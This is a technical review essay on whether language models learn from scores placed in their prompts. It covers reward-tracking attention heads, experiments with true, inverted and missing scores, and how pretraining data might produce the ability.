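A list of eight examples is short enough to produce high correlations by chance. If a head's products are unrelated to the scores, its SEI on a single list will exceed 0.6 about 6% of the time. Kaneko and Baldwin report 81 heads above this threshold out of 1,808 across the five models, which is fewer than the 100 or so expected by chance alone.

That would be damning if each SEI came from one prompt, but this seems unlikely. A Spearman correlation over eight different scores can take only certain values, and those near this range are 0.64, 0.67, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.79. Three of the five maximum SEIs in the table above (0.65, 0.68 and 0.72) are not among them. With one prompt per SEI, about 1% of the heads, or nearly 20, should also have scored above 0.8 by chance, but none did. These figures suggest that Kaneko and Baldwin averaged over prompts,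 though they do not mention doing so.

The SEI of an unrelated head has a standard deviation of about 0.38 on one list of eight, but only about 0.04 when averaged over 100 independent lists, so chance is very unlikely to produce an average of 0.6. Averaging does not rule out a preference for later examples, which would raise the SEI in every sorted list.

The totals are puzzling because they don't match the number of heads in the models. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values (a key-value head). *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) lists 32 layers with 32 attention heads each for Llama 3.1 8B, the next version of Llama3-8B. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists eight key-value heads per layer for the same model. The other configurations below come from Ettinger and colleagues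 and the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Model | Heads counted | Query heads | Key-value heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 256 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Olmo3-7B | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Olmo3-32B | 512 | 2,560 | 512 |
| Qwen3-4B | 144 | 1,152 | 288 |

Two of the totals match the number of key-value heads, but those for Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-4B don't match any head count. Counting key-value heads would also be strange, because computing the SEI requires a query, and each query head has its own. Kaneko and Baldwin may have averaged the queries within each group or examined only some of the heads.

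If the count of high-SEI heads is complete and only the totals are wrong, the share in these four models is about 0.6% to 1.2%, not 3.5% to 4.9%. If the count comes from a sample of heads, the models contain more high-SEI heads than the table shows. The discrepancy does not undermine the claim that some heads have a high SEI, but it makes the percentages unreliable.

### Reward labels in Qwen3-32B

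Song and colleagues avoided the sorting problem by assigning the reward labels 1 and 10 at random. They compared these prompts with a baseline prompt in which every label was 1, using 100 creative-writing questions with five earlier responses each. For each head in the last 32 of the model's 64 layers, they averaged the attention to the words of each response and subtracted the baseline average. They then correlated this difference with the reward across all 500 responses.

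Of 2,048 heads, 597 had a correlation significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about 102. Of these, 249 attended more to responses with a reward of 10 and 348 to responses with a reward of 1. Song and colleagues compare this to classical reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from failures as well as successes.

Their total of 2,048 heads matches the model, which has 32 layers of 64 heads. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that the 64 heads in each layer share eight key-value heads. The 597 results are therefore not independent, but the excess over chance is far too large for this dependence to explain.

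Since the two prompts differed only in their reward labels, the labels must have caused the changes in attention. This is stronger evidence of sensitivity to scores than the SEI analysis provides. The size of the effect is much less clear, because Song and colleagues report how many heads passed the significance test but not how strong the correlations were. With 500 observations, a correlation of 0.09 is enough to pass. At that level, the reward accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a head's attention.

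A head can also show a significant correlation without distinguishing between responses. As the previous section explained, a head that attends strongly to the token "10" has less attention left for all the words in the prompt. With five random labels per prompt, a response's own label correlates at $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.45, with the number of tens in the prompt. A head whose attention to all five responses falls by the same amount for each additional ten could therefore show a correlation as strong as −0.45, about five times the size needed for significance. This might account for some of the surplus of heads that favour low rewards.

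The experiment also uses only two reward values, so it cannot distinguish a head that reacts to the token "10" from one that ranks scores. Doing so would require a wider range of rewards.

Heads that responded to rewards were most common in the earliest layers that Song and colleagues examined. Layers 33 to 38 averaged 29.7 significant heads each, compared with 12.2 in the last six layers. Most of the significant heads favoured high rewards between layers 44 and 51, but low rewards in the last layers. The number of significant heads might peak even earlier, since the analysis left out the first half of the model.

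The high-SEI heads in the other study lie deeper, mostly between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the way through the model. Both findings can be true, because the two groups measured attention to different tokens in different models. But together they don't quite fit the lookup circuit from the previous section, in which the heads that read the scores must come before the heads that attend to the responses.

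### What a head reads and what it writes

Both groups identify heads by where they attend, which depends only on queries and keys. Two heads with identical attention can pass on different information if their value and output matrices differ.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a relevant passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but contributes almost nothing towards the answer. Another gives it only 8% and makes "Yuki" considerably more likely. To capture the difference, they score the contribution of each position $j$ as

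$$\phi_{tj} = \alpha_{tj}\; u_y^\top W_O\, v_j$$

where $\alpha_{tj}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value vector, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $u_y$ is the direction that favours the correct token $y$. A head can have a large $\alpha$ and a $\phi$ of zero.

They tested the score by disabling heads while the model answered questions that share little or no wording with the passage containing the answer. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads with the highest contribution scores reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best existing attention-based method reduced it only to 0.292.

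Some of that gap comes from other differences between the methods. When Gema and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with plain attention and kept everything else the same, disabling the top 50 heads left a ROUGE-L of 0.148. Plain attention did better than the full score in the larger of their two Gemma models, where disabling the top 20 heads left a ROUGE-L of 0.118 with plain attention and 0.369 with the full score. Attention is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which heads matter.

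In the slogan prompt, two heads might each put two-thirds of their attention on the score 73. One could pass on a summary of what "Flat today, rolling tomorrow." is like, which would help with the next slogan. The other could pass on only that the last score was in the seventies, which might help the model predict the next number but would not help with the slogan. The two heads would still have the same SEI if their products were the same.

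Kaneko and Baldwin's scaling experiment changes what the heads output, so it provides some evidence beyond where they attend. It indicates that the high-SEI heads, as a group, output something that affects the model's output probabilities, but it doesn't identify what. Song and colleagues did not intervene on any heads, so it is unknown whether their 597 heads affect the text Qwen3-32B generates. The contribution score would need some adapting to test this, because it requires a correct next token, and there isn't one when the task is to write a better slogan.

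### Only fine-tuned models

Both groups examined only fine-tuned releases, not base models. If Llama3-8B has 12 high-SEI heads after fine-tuning, its base model could have had the same 12, a different 12, or none. Even a perfect control for position would not show which of these is true.

Comparing the six models with one another doesn't help either, because they differ in family, size, training data and fine-tuning. Researchers would have to compare versions of the same model, as they already do for other behaviours. For example, *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of an earlier 7B Olmo model.

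## How far scores in the prompt change what models write

Scores in the prompt change how likely a model is to repeat its earlier outputs, usually in favour of the better ones. Researchers disagree about whether scores also make the next output better. Kaneko and Baldwin found that most of the improvement disappears without scores, while Kwon and colleagues found that nearly all of it remains. The disagreement matters because pretraining or fine-tuning could produce a slight preference for well-scored text much more easily than an ability to learn from scores.

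### Scores and output probabilities

The previous section's correlation between the scores and the changes in each output's log-probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 across Kaneko and Baldwin's five models and four tasks. It was highest in Llama3-70B and lowest in Qwen3-4B. It was also a little higher for mathematics and reading comprehension than for two red-teaming tasks.

Shuffling the scores lowered every correlation to between −0.03 and 0.04. As with the Score Extraction Index, this control is ambiguous because the paper does not say whether the correlations use the original or the shuffled scores.

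Removing the scores gives a clearer result. The reading comprehension experiment compared five ways of writing the score with a prompt that had no score, and averaged the results over all models. The gain is the rise in F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

| Score format | Correlation with probability change | Gain after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal (0.82) | 0.63 | 0.19 |
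| Percentage (82%) | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Fraction (82/100) | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Points (82 points) | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Words (eighty-two percent) | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| No score | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The format of the scores hardly matters as long as they contain digits. Removing the scores eliminates about nine-tenths of the gain, which is the study's best evidence that scores improve what models write. As with the earlier result, some of this loss could come from a change in the order of the unscored examples.

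They also compared the effect of the prompt with that of training. They took one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of log-probability changes, which averaged 0.55. A cosine can be high whenever both sets of changes are mostly positive. For example, changes of (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) have a cosine of 0.71 even though they rank the outputs in opposite orders. If both the prompt and the training step made nearly all the outputs more likely, a cosine of 0.55 would be weak evidence that they favoured the same ones.

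### Improvement over many attempts

Song and colleagues report the largest gains, most strikingly on the Game of 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. After each attempt, a separate call to GPT-4.1 rated every step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certainly reachable), and later prompts included the earlier attempts with these ratings. The instructions in the prompts alternated between trying something completely different and aiming for higher rewards. The model solved 90% of the puzzles this way, compared with 49% for best-of-N, which samples attempts independently and keeps the best.

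In one sample prompt, the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. An attempt starts with 10 − 4 = 6, which scores 3, and continues with 13 − 6 = 7, which scores 0. A model that reads these scores can keep the first step and replace the second, whereas a single low score for the whole attempt would not show which step was wrong. Taking 13 − 9 = 4 and then 6 × 4 = 24 solves the puzzle.

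Both figures count a puzzle as solved if any of the 50 attempts was correct, so the difference does not come from how solved puzzles were counted. It could come partly from more varied attempts. Independent attempts often repeat the same mistake, but a model that sees its earlier attempts can avoid repeating them, even without seeing their scores.

Song and colleagues tested this by setting every score to zero and, separately, by asking for new attempts without showing scores. Both versions did worse than the full method, so the scores probably helped. The paper plots these results as curves without giving numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the 41-point gap comes from the scores. Setting scores to zero also differs from removing them, because in the Game of 24 a zero marks a step as a dead end. A model that followed these scores would avoid even the good steps.

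In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 papers, given only their titles. The score was ROUGE recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. Recall reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the abstracts, and Song and colleagues conclude that it learned from the scores.

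That is plausible, but recall does not penalise extra words, so a model that wrote a longer abstract each time would also score higher. They don't report the abstracts' lengths or a run without scores, either of which would help rule out length as the explanation.

The advantage is much smaller in some other tests. Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of AIME problems with scores in the prompt and 43.3% with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own work in words. In the model's thinking mode, Self-Refine did better, at 83.3% compared with 80.0%.

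### Wrong scores and missing scores

Kwon and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on Qwen-3.5-9B with true scores, inverted scores, random scores and no scores. The tasks were two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. On the Python problems, the score is the share of tests a program passes. All four versions of the loop did better than independent attempts, and their improvement curves were nearly the same. The model did slightly worse with inverted scores than with true ones on the Python problems.

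The results are evidence against a large effect on these problems, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that scores could still help by several percentage points. On MBPP+, the share of tests passed was 0.028 higher with true scores than with random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.098. On HumanEval+, it was 0.037 higher with true scores than with missing ones, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.130.

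In these runs, each version produced its own attempts, so the prompts differed in more than their scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that kept the same five attempts in the prompt and changed only the scores. They tested six models on 30 problems from each Python benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, true scores brought no improvement over a prompt without attempts. In another 133, true scores helped, but random or inverted scores did at least as well. Only 14 pairs were "reward-sensitive", meaning that true scores beat both random and inverted scores.

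The figure of 14 is weaker evidence against any use of scores than it looks, because it is lower than chance alone would produce without ties. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would come first among the three conditions about a third of the time, or in about 49 of the 147 pairs that improved.

Ties are the likely explanation, since Kwon and colleagues count a tie with random or inverted scores as insensitivity. If the scores had no effect, 14 wins would imply that about 42 pairs had an outright winner and 105 had a tie for first place. A tie can easily happen when a model passes every test under two conditions, and true scores then can't do better. So the count doesn't show whether scores matter. It would be more useful to know how often true scores won among the pairs without a tie for first place.

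They sorted the problems from the earlier runs, where attempts accumulated, into the same categories, and reward-sensitive cases accounted for up to half of the improvement on MBPP+. That is still compatible with a weak effect, but it is far more than 14 out of 147 (about 10%).

If the scores don't produce most of the improvement, the attempts in the prompt must produce it. Kwon and colleagues tried damaging those attempts. On MBPP, the average score was 0.245 when the prompt contained attempts from a full run, 0.243 after they shuffled the lines in the middle of each program, and 0.242 after they inserted a token that stopped the code from running. The average fell to 0.122 when the prompt contained programs for a different problem. The model apparently benefits from seeing relevant pieces of code, even in the wrong order.

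They also found that attempts from a full run were no more useful than ten fresh samples, which gave 0.250. The improvement therefore looks like a one-off benefit from having attempts in the prompt, with little learning from one round to the next.

### Replaying earlier attempts

Scores have a clearer effect on whether a model repeats an earlier attempt. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts in the prompt. For the best and the worst, they calculated how much including the attempt in the prompt raised its average log-probability per token. They also sampled new programs and counted how many matched each one in structure.

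| Prompt | Log-probability gain, worst attempt | Log-probability gain, best attempt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True scores | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| This attempt's score inverted | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, this attempt first | 0.482 | 0.203 | 2.4% | 5.5% |
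| True scores, this attempt last | 0.466 | 0.239 | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True scores, reasoning before the answer | 0.434 | 0.162 | 1.3% | 5.7% |

As expected, a true low score makes the worst attempt less likely compared with no score, and an inverted score makes it more likely. Kwon and colleagues call the effect small because adding a score to the unscored prompt changes the log-probability by at most 0.058, about 14% of the 0.416 that comes from showing the attempt at all. The difference between a true and an inverted score is 0.114, about 27% of the same amount.

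These changes are per token, so they add up over a whole program. For a 50-token program, the score's effect of 0.058 per token makes the program about 18 times as likely, while the effect of showing the program, 0.416 per token, makes it about a billion times as likely. The score's effect is much smaller, but it isn't negligible. It shows up only faintly in the samples because most exact programs are still very unlikely.

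Position can matter more than the score. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, while inverting its score lowered the rate only to 1.6%. An appendix gives 14.9% and 2.4% for these two conditions, so differences of about a point are uncertain, but the effect of position is far larger. Adding five more copies of the best attempt raised the rate further, to 22.8%.

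The same move barely helped the worst attempt, which went from 2.5% to 3.2%. Being last seems to help mainly when the model is already inclined to write something similar, or when the score is high. Kwon and colleagues did not move the best attempt to the end without its score, so their data cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a list sorted from worst to best, like Kaneko and Baldwin's, puts the best output where models are most likely to repeat it.

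Low scores did little to stop models from repeating the attempts in the prompt. When the prompt included none of the ten attempts, 16.3% of new programs happened to match one of them. When it included the attempts with their true scores, 30.5% did. Marking all ten as failures only reduced this to about 27%, and an instruction to try a different direction left it at about 30%.

The row for reasoning shows that when the model wrote a short thought before its answer, it repeated the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst, compared with 1.2 times without the thought. Models may use scores much better when they can discuss them. But the experiment had no version with reasoning and without scores, so the model may have recognised the better program without relying on the scores.

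### Right-or-wrong feedback and random labels

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) studied a related kind of learning with simpler feedback. The models sorted queries into categories, such as the 77 types of request in a banking dataset, without seeing a list of the categories. After each guess, the prompt included feedback in words on whether the guess was right, but not the correct answer if it was wrong. This is called bandit feedback. Each query was new, so the prompt was not a scored context.

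Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the banking queries rose from 6.2% to 72.2% when the prompt contained a random tenth of its earlier correct guesses and none of its wrong ones. When the prompt contained all the guesses with truthful feedback, the models hardly learned. Accuracy also barely improved when the feedback was removed or inverted.

Much of this success comes from the program that filters out wrong guesses. The feedback is then the same after every remaining guess, so the model can simply imitate what it sees. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that putting the highest-scoring attempts in the prompt produced better results than putting in the lowest-scoring ones. In both cases, a program outside the model used the scores to select what the model saw.

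One of Monea and colleagues' results does suggest that the model itself uses the feedback. Models given random subsets of their earlier guesses still learned to some extent when wrong guesses were included, but not when the feedback was missing. They learned less than they did from correct guesses alone, which Monea and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in learning from mistakes.

Mistakes in this task are also nearly uninformative. If a model assigns equal probability to all 77 categories, a correct guess provides about 6.3 bits about the query's category, while a wrong guess rules out one category and provides about 0.02 bits.

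An older finding about in-context learning helps explain why feedback matters in some experiments and not in others. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the labels of the examples in a prompt with random ones, and the models still performed well. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the form of the examples and the kind of input matter more than the labels, and they argue that scores work the same way.

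But models do use labels when the category names are meaningless. Monea and colleagues cite later studies in which models learned such categories, and they ran their own test, replacing each of 150 category names with a string such as "label5". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when the prompt contained its correct guesses, and models did not improve without feedback. Random labels do little harm when a model has already learned which answer belongs to which input, but it cannot use that knowledge when the names are arbitrary. Model size also seems to affect how much models rely on labels, as a later section discusses.

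### What fits together and what does not

Kaneko and Baldwin's high correlations could come from a small effect, because rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. Suppose three slogans with scores of 41, 58 and 73 gain 0.400, 0.401 and 0.402 in log-probability. The rank correlation is 1, but the scores have made almost no difference to what the model writes.

In their own data, as the number of examples increased from 2 to 32, the changes in log-probability shrank roughly in proportion to that number. The correlation, which reflects the order of the changes rather than their size, stayed about the same.

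This resolves only part of the conflict between the two studies, because their results also differ on whether better attempts gain more. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the worst attempt gained more than the best even with true scores (0.360 against 0.173). Moving the best attempt to the end raised its gain only to 0.239. If the other outputs followed the same pattern, Kaneko and Baldwin would have found a negative correlation.

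Kwon and colleagues remove one attempt at a time, while Kaneko and Baldwin remove the whole scored context. The best program may resemble others in the prompt, so removing it alone may change little. An unusual, faulty program also starts with a lower probability, so seeing it in the prompt can raise that probability more. But this second effect should also produce a clearly negative correlation in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment when scores are absent, and they found a correlation of 0.06.

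The studies also disagree about what happens when the scores disappear.

| Study | What the model writes | Feedback in the prompt | Result without informative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Baldwin | Prompts for reading comprehension | One number per output | Gain falls from 0.19 to 0.02 |
| Song and colleagues | Arithmetic, stories, actions in ScienceWorld | Numbers per step or per response | Lower success with all scores at zero |
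| Monea and colleagues | Categories for queries | Right or wrong, in words | Almost no gain |
| Kwon and colleagues | Python programs, actions in ScienceWorld | One number per attempt | Almost the same gain |

ScienceWorld allows the best comparison because two groups used it. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini and showed a reward after every action, so the model could see which actions had made progress. Kwon and colleagues mostly tested Qwen-3.5-9B, a much weaker agent there, and described the scores as total returns for whole episodes. Even a model that reads scores well would find it harder to learn from a single total than from a reward after each action.

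The two teams also measured success differently. Song and colleagues' ablation curves show the best result so far, while Kwon and colleagues plot the result of each attempt. The best result so far can rise because attempts become more varied, even if the average attempt does not improve.

Differences in the instructions are a less convincing explanation. For the Python problems, Kwon and colleagues only told the model that it would see earlier attempts and their success rates. For ScienceWorld, they told it to imitate episodes with high returns, and the scores still made little difference. But when they replaced the numbers there with words from "failure" to "success", the model did noticeably worse with inverted scores than with true ones. Such words may be easier for a model to use than numbers, though this doesn't explain the large effect Kaneko and Baldwin found with plain decimals.

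A better explanation may be that scores have more effect when they add more to what the model can work out for itself. A model can often judge a short Python program by reading it, so a score of 0.4 adds little. It is much harder to predict from a prompt's wording how well another model call will perform with it, and a model can't work out which of 150 arbitrary labels is correct just by reading them. The Game of 24 fits this explanation less well because the ratings came from GPT-4.1 itself. But it produced them in separate calls, so it didn't have to re-evaluate dozens of old attempts while writing a new one.

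No group has tested this explanation directly. The obvious experiment is to repeat Kwon and colleagues' swaps on Kaneko and Baldwin's reading-comprehension task, with the examples in random order. If the explanation is right, the choice of task also matters for finding out where the behaviour comes from. On Python problems, scores might have almost no effect on either a base model or its fine-tuned version, even if only one of them had learned to use scores.

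## What pretraining text could teach a model about scores

Pretraining can teach a model to attend to scores only where they help it predict the next token. Reviews, marked essays and league tables contain many scores, but most of them don't teach a model to find the better attempts and build on them, which is what it needs to do in a scored context. Kaneko and Baldwin attribute the reward-tracking heads to pretraining but don't examine any training text, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions. Those studies suggest that ordinary text teaches the separate parts of the skill, but it is much less clear whether it also teaches a model to combine them.

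### When a score lowers the loss

Let $X$ be the next token, $R$ the scores that have appeared so far, and $C$ the rest of the context. For an ideal predictor, reading the scores lowers the average loss by

$$H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid C, R) = I(X; R \mid C)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the token, and $I$ is conditional mutual information, the part of that uncertainty that only the scores can remove. If a review's wording already makes its verdict obvious, the star rating barely improves the prediction of the next sentence, so training puts little pressure on the model to use it.

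When a rating follows its text, as in a review that ends with "4 out of 5" or an essay with a mark at the bottom, the model learns to predict the rating from the text. Earlier ratings on the page also help because they show the scale and how generous the reviewers are, but the most useful ones belong to similar texts, whether those ratings are high or low. The best attention pattern therefore follows similarity, while the value vectors carry the ratings, as in the construction by Xie and colleagues. A model could become very good at predicting ratings without forming any reward-tracking heads.

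Many shopping sites print the star rating above the review. A one-star rating makes words like "broke" and "refund" more likely, so the model learns to write reviews that match a given rating. For this it mostly needs the latest rating. If it also uses earlier reviews, the most useful are those with the same rating. On a page with reviews of one, five, two and five stars, a model about to write another two-star review should attend to the earlier two-star review rather than the five-star ones.

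A head trained on such pages could easily be mistaken for one that favours high scores. In the slogan prompt, the request for a higher score might lead it to attend to 73, the closest available match. Asking for a slogan that would score 41 would distinguish the two kinds of head.

The closest match to a scored context is an attempt log, a record of successive scored attempts at one task. Examples include an engineer's notes on tuning a model, a competitor's submission history in a programming contest, and a series of code changes with the running time after each. The next attempt is usually a modified version of a good earlier one, so a model can predict it by finding the best attempt and copying most of it.

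But predicting the next trial requires the scores only if the log contains setbacks. Suppose an engineer tries learning rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 and gets accuracies of 71%, 78% and 74%. The next trial will probably be near 0.03, but the model can only predict this from the accuracies. If every trial had improved on the last, the model could copy the latest setting and ignore the results.

We can calculate the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose a log lists three settings with their scores, and the engineer always continues from the best one. The table gives the average loss, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), for an ideal predictor that ignores the scores. A predictor that uses them has a loss of zero.

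| How often the latest setting is the best | Loss without reading the scores |
|---|---|
| One time in three | 1.10 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.39 |
| Always | 0 |

People who publish their logs often leave out the failures, which are the cases that would teach a model to read scores. A model trained on logs without failures would learn to build on the latest attempt. It would then do well on Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts, which run from worst to best, without reading the scores.

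Ranked forum answers have a similar problem. Sites usually put the answer with the most votes first, so an answer's position already reveals most of what its vote count would. The answers also come from different people, who are not necessarily trying to improve on the one above, and the next answer is usually worse. The software that extracts text from web pages may also drop the vote counts.

### How common scored documents might be

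In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume that natural text is unlikely to contain many strict in-context prompts, meaning lists of inputs with their outputs. The assumption is reasonable, though not based on a count, and logs of attempts that include setbacks are presumably even rarer.

Rare documents can add up to many tokens in a large corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If one token in ten thousand belonged to a useful attempt log, pretraining would include 590 million such tokens. At one in a million, it would include 5.9 million, spread so thinly that almost every weight update would come from other text.

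Where those tokens appear also matters. If the same 5.9 million tokens were all in the 100-billion-token midtraining mixture, they would make up 59 tokens in every million instead of one. A small set of synthetic problems with graded solutions could therefore matter more than all the attempt logs on the web.

Because the Olmo 3 data are public, researchers could estimate directly how often attempt logs appear and how many contain setbacks. They could search for pages where a label such as "score", "accuracy" or "votes" recurs with different numbers. They would then need to read a sample to identify the attempt logs, because the search would also return football results and product specifications.

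### Two routes from text to heads

One hypothesis is that scored documents train reward-tracking heads directly. When a model learns to predict the next attempt in a log of scored attempts, training would strengthen the attention patterns that pick out the better earlier attempts. Over many logs, this would produce heads that mainly attend to those attempts.

The other hypothesis is that the heads are general-purpose parts, which formed for other reasons and happen to respond to scores. The parts would be number comparison, copying and pattern completion. Consider this passage, which contains no ratings and no attempts:

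```
Ashby has 4,100 residents, Colby has 5,800 and Selby has 7,300.
The largest of the three is
```

To predict "Selby", a model has to find the largest number and retrieve the name that goes with it. A head whose query-key products rise with the numbers would help. In the slogan prompt, the same head would give its largest product to 73 and have a Score Extraction Index of 1. Election reports, sports results and company accounts contain many sentences like this, so pretraining could produce such heads even if the corpus contained no attempt logs. Sentences about the smallest or cheapest item could likewise produce heads that favour low numbers.

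This second hypothesis is weakest on how the parts connect. Finding the largest number and copying a town's name is simpler than finding the highest-scoring slogan and writing a similar one. For the slogan task, the words "higher score" have to trigger the comparison, and later layers have to use the result to choose which slogan to build on. A model could learn to compare numbers in pretraining but learn this connection much later or not at all.

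Kaneko and Baldwin's comparison of score formats is slight evidence for reuse. The correlation between attention and score was 0.45 for decimals, 0.42 for fractions, 0.41 for points and 0.36 for numbers written as words. Heads that had learned one layout of scored document would probably not transfer so well. But scored documents on the web use many formats, so training on them directly could produce the same flexibility.

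A sharper comparison would replace the label "score" with an irrelevant one, such as "page number", and keep the numbers the same. Heads that learned from scored documents should respond much less, while general number-comparison heads should still rank the numbers. Researchers could also test the heads on the passage about towns. A mixed result seems most likely, in which the model learns the parts from common text and learns to connect them from a much smaller number of scored documents.

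### Which properties of the data matter

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied the training data to see when in-context learning appears. They used images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight labelled characters, followed by a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels in its weights or look for the same character earlier in the sequence.

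In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times. Words in natural text repeat in a similar way, since a rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear there again. To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the model two unfamiliar characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The model could do better than chance only by reading the labels in the sequence.

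In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer. Neither burstiness nor a large number of characters was enough alone. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence.

Scores have some of these properties. A 9 is an excellent mark out of 10 and a terrible one out of 100, so a model can't memorise whether a 9 is good, but the scale usually stays the same within a document. Attempts at the same task also tend to appear together on a page. These conditions should favour interpreting scores from context over memorising what each number means. But no character in the experiment was better than another, and the model only had to find a match and copy its label. The results therefore support the idea that copying is reused,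 but they don't explain how a model would learn to prefer the best attempt.

Chan and colleagues also found a trade-off that may carry over to scores. In most of their experiments, data that improved in-context learning weakened the model's memory for labels, and vice versa. One model did both well only when the data had a skewed distribution, with a few very common characters and many rare ones. By analogy, a model that can already recognise a good Python program has less to gain from learning to read the program's score. This matches the earlier suggestion that scores have more effect when the model can't judge quality without them.

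Chen and colleagues studied the same question in real text. They looked for parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs, they trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, for one step on phrases from earlier in a passage and measured how much its prediction of a later phrase improved. They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text.

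The damage cut the models' accuracy above random guessing by an average of 51% on in-context tasks. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens cut it by only about 2%. The nine tasks included changing a verb's tense, identifying antonyms and recognising palindromes. Accuracy after fine-tuning on the tasks was almost the same with either kind of damage, so the models had mainly lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt.

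The most relevant result for reward-tracking heads is that exact repetition was not essential. When Chen and colleagues damaged only the looser parallels and left repeated phrases alone, accuracy still fell by 38%, and even performance on a pure copying task fell by 82%. Training on loose, varied parallels apparently supports in-context tasks that look quite different, as the reuse hypothesis requires. For example, a model could learn to continue a list of slogans from text that contains no slogans.

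The 51% figure doesn't measure how much of this text a model needs to acquire the ability. The models had already finished pretraining, and replacing the token that a model would expect from a parallel with a random one trains it to ignore the parallel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is more aggressive than leaving the tokens out. The effect was also smaller in the largest model, whose margin over guessing fell from 38.7 points to 24.0, a drop of 38%. Random damage slightly raised that model's margin, to 41.2 points.

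A 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues, cited in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), examined how the data distribution affects the emergence of sparse attention, where a head concentrates on a few positions. It reported benefits from repetition. A head needs this sort of concentration to pick out the best of several scores, though it can concentrate without ranking anything.

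### Quality tags in pretraining data

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added ratings to pretraining text and measured what the model learned from them. In one experiment, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on a program's estimate of its toxicity. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of this text, using ordinary next-token prediction, and then had it generate text following the "good" marker.

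A model trained on text with rating markers produced output with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. The markers also reduced personal information in generated text and style errors in Python code. So next-token training can teach a model to use ratings without reinforcement learning.

But the model only needed to attend to the latest marker, good or bad, and copy its value, which doesn't require comparing ratings. A head that does this attends equally to both markers, and only the information it copies differs, so it would not count as reward-tracking. The markers were also much easier to learn from than ratings on the web, because every sentence had one, the same program assigned them all, and there were only two values.

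Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the markers only in fine-tuning, over 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. These models wrote more toxic text than the model that had seen markers from the start. This suggests that scored text may have a more lasting effect if the model sees it early. However, the fine-tuned models saw at most half as many tagged tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

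Researchers could make pretraining text more like a scored context by listing several versions of the same passage in random order, each followed by a score from 0 to 100, and then adding a better version at the end. To predict that better version, a model would have to compare the scores.

### Transformers trained on rewards

Research on small transformers shows what training can produce when a model has to read rewards. The closest parallel to attempt logs is algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022. They recorded the complete histories of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm as it learned many tasks from scratch, then trained a transformer on those histories to predict the next action. The actions improve over the course of a history, so the transformer has to continue the improvement to predict them well.

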